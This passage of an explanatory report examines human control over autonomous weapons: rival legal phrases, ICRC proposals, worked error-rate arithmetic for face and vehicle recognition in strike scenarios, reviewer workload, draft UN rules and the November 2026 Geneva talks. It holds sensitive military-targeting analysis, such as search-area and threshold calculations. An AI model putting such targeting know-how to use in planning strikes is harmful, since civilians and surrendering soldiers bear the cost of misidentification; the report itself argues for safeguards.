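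Neither Amodei's statement nor the Pentagon's replies give an error rate for target identification. Amodei's warning concerns general-purpose models from February 2026, and newer ones are more capable. Wood and colleagues argue that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another, so the warning is weak evidence about a system built only to detect warships.

The Pentagon could produce some of the missing evidence itself. According to the district court's order, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before operational use. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the results with earlier baselines and human answers. A similar comparison for target identification would need realistic images, soldiers judging the same cases, and tens of thousands of trials spread over many sites. The Pentagon would have to repeat the comparison for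 each new model.

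## What human control of a strike requires

Even a well-tested weapon needs people to decide where it may search, what it may attack and when it must stop. Campaigners call the minimum human role "meaningful human control", which means that people know enough about an attack, and have enough time and authority, to be responsible for it. Governments have debated since 2014 whether to require such control and what it would involve.

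### Rival phrases for the human role

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group wanted people to control each individual attack, not just approve a type of weapon in advance. The word "meaningful" excludes, for example, an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on without knowing what the weapon will hit. In 2021, Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* cited the UN panel's account of the Kargu-2 in Libya as a sign that autonomous weapons were coming into use without specific rules.

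Since 2012, the United States directive on autonomous weapons has instead called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version, which the think tank CNAS (2023) published with comments, applies from design to use and includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically.

A requirement for human judgement is easier to meet than a requirement for human control. A commander who studies a valley, chooses a weapon and launches it has exercised judgement, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. The word "appropriate" also lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation. For a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, that role could be deciding when to switch the gun on. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should adopt meaningful human control instead. The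 Pentagon seems to be moving the other way, since its January 2026 memo on AI may have dropped even the requirement that operators exercise judgement.

The wording has also weakened in the international talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a 2024 draft would have banned the use of these weapons without human control and judgement. Under the *Rolling text* of December 2025, drafted by the governments' expert group (the GGE on LAWS), states "should" instead ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026, delegates were discussing "control and human judgement". The word "meaningful" had gone, and the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

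The new word order could matter because "human" now clearly describes only the judgement, so a government could argue that a machine may exercise control as long as a person has judged the plan. In the September talks recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Italy said that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", while France took the text to mean that humans control the systems.

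### The Red Cross position on weapons that target people

The ICRC's president has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban unpredictable ones and restrict the rest. The ban on targeting people would apply however attentive the operator was. The wording proposed in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would cover weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents people. It would therefore cover a drone that targets men with rifles, but not one that targets tanks, even though tanks have people inside.

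The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The victims could be civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would obtain the weapons. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, renewed the call for a ban.

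For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow attacks only on military objectives "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The status of other objects can change with their use, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and civilian passengers in the afternoon. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning, but a weapon that attacked it in the afternoon would kill civilians even if it identified the bus correctly.

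A government could object that such a ban protects enemy soldiers from a precise drone but not from an artillery shell that might kill more bystanders. The objection is fair where the drone would replace the shell. The ban also does not cover decision-support systems such as Lavender, which need other limits.

### Requirements that follow from the errors

Neither "meaningful control" nor "appropriate judgment" tells a commander what to do. The measured errors point to more specific requirements.

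A camera can't show whether an armed man is a fighter or a farmer, so even a perfect detector can select the wrong people. A weapon working alone should therefore attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. This limit would burden an army heavily, because many drones in Ukraine hunt soldiers and pickup trucks, and a person would still have to approve each of those attacks. It also wouldn't protect a tank crew that tries to surrender.

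**Limit the area and duration.** A commander can estimate precision only by knowing roughly who and what is in the area. The expected number of mistaken attacks on civilian vehicles is about

r × A × T × p

where r is the number of civilian vehicles that enter each square kilometre per hour, A is the area in square kilometres, T is the number of hours the weapon searches, and p is the chance that it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target and attacks it. Suppose a weapon searches 10 square kilometres, one civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre every two hours, and p is 1%. The expected number is 0.05 per hour, or 1.2 per day. To keep it to 0.01, the commander would have to stop the search after 12 minutes. If only one civilian vehicle entered each square kilometre every 100 hours, the same weapon could search for 10 hours.

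A limit on the number of attacks is also useful, because it caps the damage if the estimate of r or p is wrong. All these limits have military disadvantages. An army can't leave weapons waiting in ambush for days, it needs more drones and fresh reconnaissance, and an enemy who learns the time limit can wait it out.

**The threshold should be set in advance and checked on the local population.** Operators who find too few targets are tempted to lower the threshold, as British police forces did when they reversed a stricter setting. Someone outside the unit that wants the strike should therefore set it, and the unit should be free to raise it during a mission but not lower it. The local check is needed because a threshold tested on one population can produce over a hundred times as many false matches in another.

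The main drawback of testing is delay. To test face recognition properly, an army would have to film very large numbers of local people before its first strike, and this may be impossible until it enters the area. Recording the faces of people under occupation is also a serious intrusion, and the army could later use the recordings for other purposes. Vehicle recognition is easier to test because the army can film local tractors, buses and lorries without identifying anyone.

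A strike should require evidence independent of the match, to protect people who merely look like someone on a list. In the example of 100,000 people, careful review and an intercepted call still left 10% to 22% of the matches wrong. If analysts also required an informant's sighting that was equally good and truly independent, 98% to 99% of the remaining matches would be correct. But the force would find only about 29 of the 100 listed people, and would often lose a target while waiting for the evidence.

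Checks that seem independent may cover only one kind of error. Funk describes a trial by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in which one drone searched for a moving military vehicle and another approached it as if to attack. In the field, the tracking software too often attached sensor data to the wrong vehicle's track, so the laboratory seated the two drones' operators together to compare videos and confirm both drones were following the same vehicle. This is a good check on the tracker, but a second video of the same vehicle would not show who was driving it.

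**Reviewers need enough time and real authority to refuse.** People often accept false matches, especially when they are hurried or have already seen the machine's answer. If a headquarters proposed 1,000 targets a day, about the pace of the first day of the Iran war, one officer could check each for 20 seconds and finish in less than six hours. Checking each for 30 minutes would require 63 officers working eight-hour shifts, or 125 if two people judged each target separately. A large military could find that many people, but training them would take time, and some targets would move before the review ended.

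Authority to refuse is harder to measure. A headquarters could test it by secretly adding target files it knows are wrong. If it added 50 and reviewers approved 20, they would have missed 40% of the errors. The headquarters would also learn whether officers suffered for refusing targets. It would need a reliable way to keep the test files from reaching a weapon.

Someone has to be able to stop the weapon after the operator has approved the strike, because a man may raise his hands or a family may drive up. A weapon used near civilians should break off the attack if its control link fails. These safeguards will stop some strikes that would have succeeded, and the enemy may be able to locate the operator from the radio signal.

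**Human control requires records that let people count errors.** Most autonomous drones destroy the evidence when they explode. Before the final approach, the drone should send an image of the target, the score, the threshold, the software version and the name of the person responsible. The force should also record rejected targets and investigate what the weapon hit. Otherwise nobody can tell how often the software was wrong or whether reviewers ever refused a strike. Sending the records uses radio capacity that may be scarce, and an enemy could capture them. Commanders may also dislike the records because they could become evidence in a trial.

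### A commander in a town and tanks on an evacuated front

The same requirements can rule out one autonomous attack and allow another. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), collects realistic scenarios for examining such differences. The two cases here use invented numbers of people and vehicles.

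In the first case, a drone searches a town for one listed commander. It records 5,000 people, and intelligence officers think there is a 50% chance that the commander is there. In NIST's long-range test, FarSight had a miss rate of 32% at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 1%. At those rates, the search would be expected to produce 50 false matches and 0.34 correct ones, so fewer than 1% of matches would be correct.

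Suppose the army raises the threshold until the FPIR is one in 100,000, and the software then misses the commander 90% of the time. The expected numbers of false and correct matches are both 0.05, so a match is as likely to be wrong as right. If analysts also require an intercepted call, and one is available for 80% of correct matches and 5% of false ones, about 94% of the remaining matches are correct. But the process has only a 4% chance of finding the commander, and it can't show whether he has surrendered or whether children are in the next room.

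In the second case, drones search for armoured vehicles on a front that civilians have left. The area contains 40 enemy armoured vehicles and two abandoned tractors. If the detector finds 60% of the armoured vehicles and mistakes 5% of other vehicles for them, it makes on average 24 correct detections and 0.1 false ones. More than 99% of its detections are therefore correct, a much higher share than in the town, even though the detector is mediocre.

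The result depends on the evacuation. If 200 civilian vehicles are still there, the expected number of false detections rises to 10, and only 71% of detections are correct. The army's own tanks also have to stay out of the area, because both sides may use the same model of tank.

| Requirement | Commander in a town | Armoured vehicles on an evacuated front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target type | a person, whose legal status can change | military by nature |
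| Area and duration | the crowd changes all day | possible while the army can confirm that civilians are absent |
| Threshold | needs a large test on local faces | needs a test on local vehicles |
| Independent evidence | essential for each match | mainly evidence that the area is empty |
| Time and authority | a person examines each strike | a commander can examine the plan before launch |
| Way to abort | needed until impact | a short time limit and a fixed boundary may be enough |
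| Records | face, score and supporting evidence | image, location and result |

The type of target is enough to rule out an autonomous attack in the town, and even a person approving each match would need strong additional evidence. The software might be more useful for showing analysts where to look. On the evacuated front, a commander could reasonably let the drones attack autonomously for a short period. People hiding in an abandoned vehicle would still be at risk if a drone mistook it for a tank, so the army would need to check for them before launch.

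### Jamming, speed and other objections

Jamming is the strongest practical argument for autonomy, because a drone that always needs an operator may never reach its target if the enemy cuts the link. But automatic final guidance already lets a person choose the target before the link fails. Since 2024, both armies in Ukraine have also flown drones that receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect. On an evacuated front, an army can also rely on limits set before launch. In a town, losing the link removes the only way to react to a surrender, so jamming there is a reason to break off the attack.

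Missile defence sometimes has to act too fast for a person to approve each shot. The requirements allow for this, because a missile is military by nature and a commander can decide when to switch the defence on. These defences still need reliable identification. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile, and the battery shot it down, killing both crew. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited. A drone searching for trucks or people rarely has to act within seconds to save anyone.

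Some governments object that "meaningful" is too vague for a treaty, but "appropriate" and the law's existing duty to do everything "feasible" are also vague. Lawyers can make such words more precise with specific duties, such as a maximum search time. The risk is that states will agree on the phrase without those duties. Russia, for example, told the September talks that human control was important for complying with the law, but that states should choose its forms and methods themselves.

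A more difficult objection is that human control during design and planning may be enough. CNA, a US research organisation that studies military operations, gives this view some support (CNA, 2018). It notes that friendly fire caused 17% of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003, and concludes that requiring a person to make the final decision to fire would not eliminate risks to civilians. Forces in Afghanistan did better from 2009 by moving some checks earlier, for example by studying the normal pattern of life in an area before an operation.

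Early checks are therefore valuable, and several of the requirements depend on them. They work best when little can change between the check and the strike, as on a guarded front with no civilians. They can't account for a man who surrendered a minute before the strike, and a weapon's designers can't foresee every place where an army will use it.

Human approval can also be a formality, as the accounts of 20-second checks on Lavender's targets suggest. The quality of the review makes a large difference, since reviewers with good pictures and no time limit rejected most false matches. A force that can't give reviewers time, information and authority should not count their approval as a safeguard. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, similarly argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can bear meaningful responsibility only if they have meaningful control, and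 it welcomes measures that help users understand the weapon.

### What the draft rules contain

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS included many of these requirements in some form.

| Requirement | December 2025 draft |
| --- | --- |
| Target type | restricts use to "military objects", but has no ban on targeting people |
| Area and duration | limits both, and also the number of attacks |
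| Threshold | bars the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person, and calls for realistic simulations and less bias, but no test on the local population |
| Independent evidence | nothing specific |
| Time and authority | calls for training, clear displays and measures against automation bias, but no minimum time or right to refuse |
| Way to abort | requires timely deactivation "and/or" a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself |
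| Records | requires states to investigate and report possible violations internally, but not to count errors |

The "and/or" in the abort provision leaves a large loophole, because a drone that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself when its battery ran low. That would not help a soldier who had surrendered earlier. Most of the practical measures also use "should" rather than "must". The draft did, however, prohibit the use of weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

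Later versions added some safeguards and removed others. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft called for testing in realistic and variable conditions, and for identification that was adequately predictable and reliable, but it no longer restricted the weapons to military objectives by nature.

The group's final report, adopted on 4 September, affirms that existing law applies, prohibits some uses, requires control and human judgement, and includes measures on risk and accountability. Austria told the preparatory talks that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. France listed what was still missing, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical details of testing. Those gaps affect the threshold most, because retraining or changing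 settings can invalidate earlier test results.

The working definition also affects control. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. Because the definition is based on capability, it includes a drone that can attack alone even if its owner normally keeps a person in charge. Sari points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the weapon that attacks it may change from one strike to the next. It may therefore be impossible to say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon and needs a legal review.

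The definition distinguishes a specific group of targets chosen by people from a category of targets. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a particular formation that personnel have identified is a specific group. A drone sent to attack one tank column that a commander has already seen might fall outside the definition, whereas a drone sent to find any tanks in the area would be covered. The distinction makes sense while the column stays where the commander saw it, but becomes less clear if the drone arrives an hour later and has to find the column again.

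Governments also disagree about how much the report changes. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. It added that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepts that the report leaves out some of the progress made but considers it enough to start negotiations.

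### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Most governments wanted to negotiate binding rules. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states backing the group's text as a basis for negotiations, up from the 42 that signed a joint statement a year earlier. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher count from the November conference, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

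The main opponents were Russia and the United States. Russia said in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The United States welcomed the group's report but asked for more work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. At the November conference, according to Jurist, it favoured nonbinding norms over immediate treaty prohibitions.

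Other military powers took positions in between. China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept. India wanted more time for discussion and warned against stigmatising new technology. In its September statement, Britain supported further work without committing itself to a treaty. France was willing to negotiate an instrument and to compromise on the mandate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument that nonbinding measures could supplement.

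The talks were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that an all-night session ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November without overcoming Russia's objections. The leading group of seven had wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year.

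Governments instead told the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a nonbinding framework. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Both reactions are understandable. The group now has to write an instrument, whereas its earlier task was only to formulate elements for one. But the governments that opposed binding rules in November can oppose them again in 2028, and armies will keep buying these weapons in the meantime. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, but in March the group's chair already expected governments to miss that deadline, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

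Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it elsewhere, as governments did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, already discusses autonomous weapons and reaffirmed in resolution 80/57 that states must not use any weapon that cannot comply with the law of war. South Africa, India and South Korea warned in September against splitting the talks between forums. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could set stricter limits on targets, area and time, but Russia, the United States and China never joined the mine and cluster munition treaties and could stay out of this one too.
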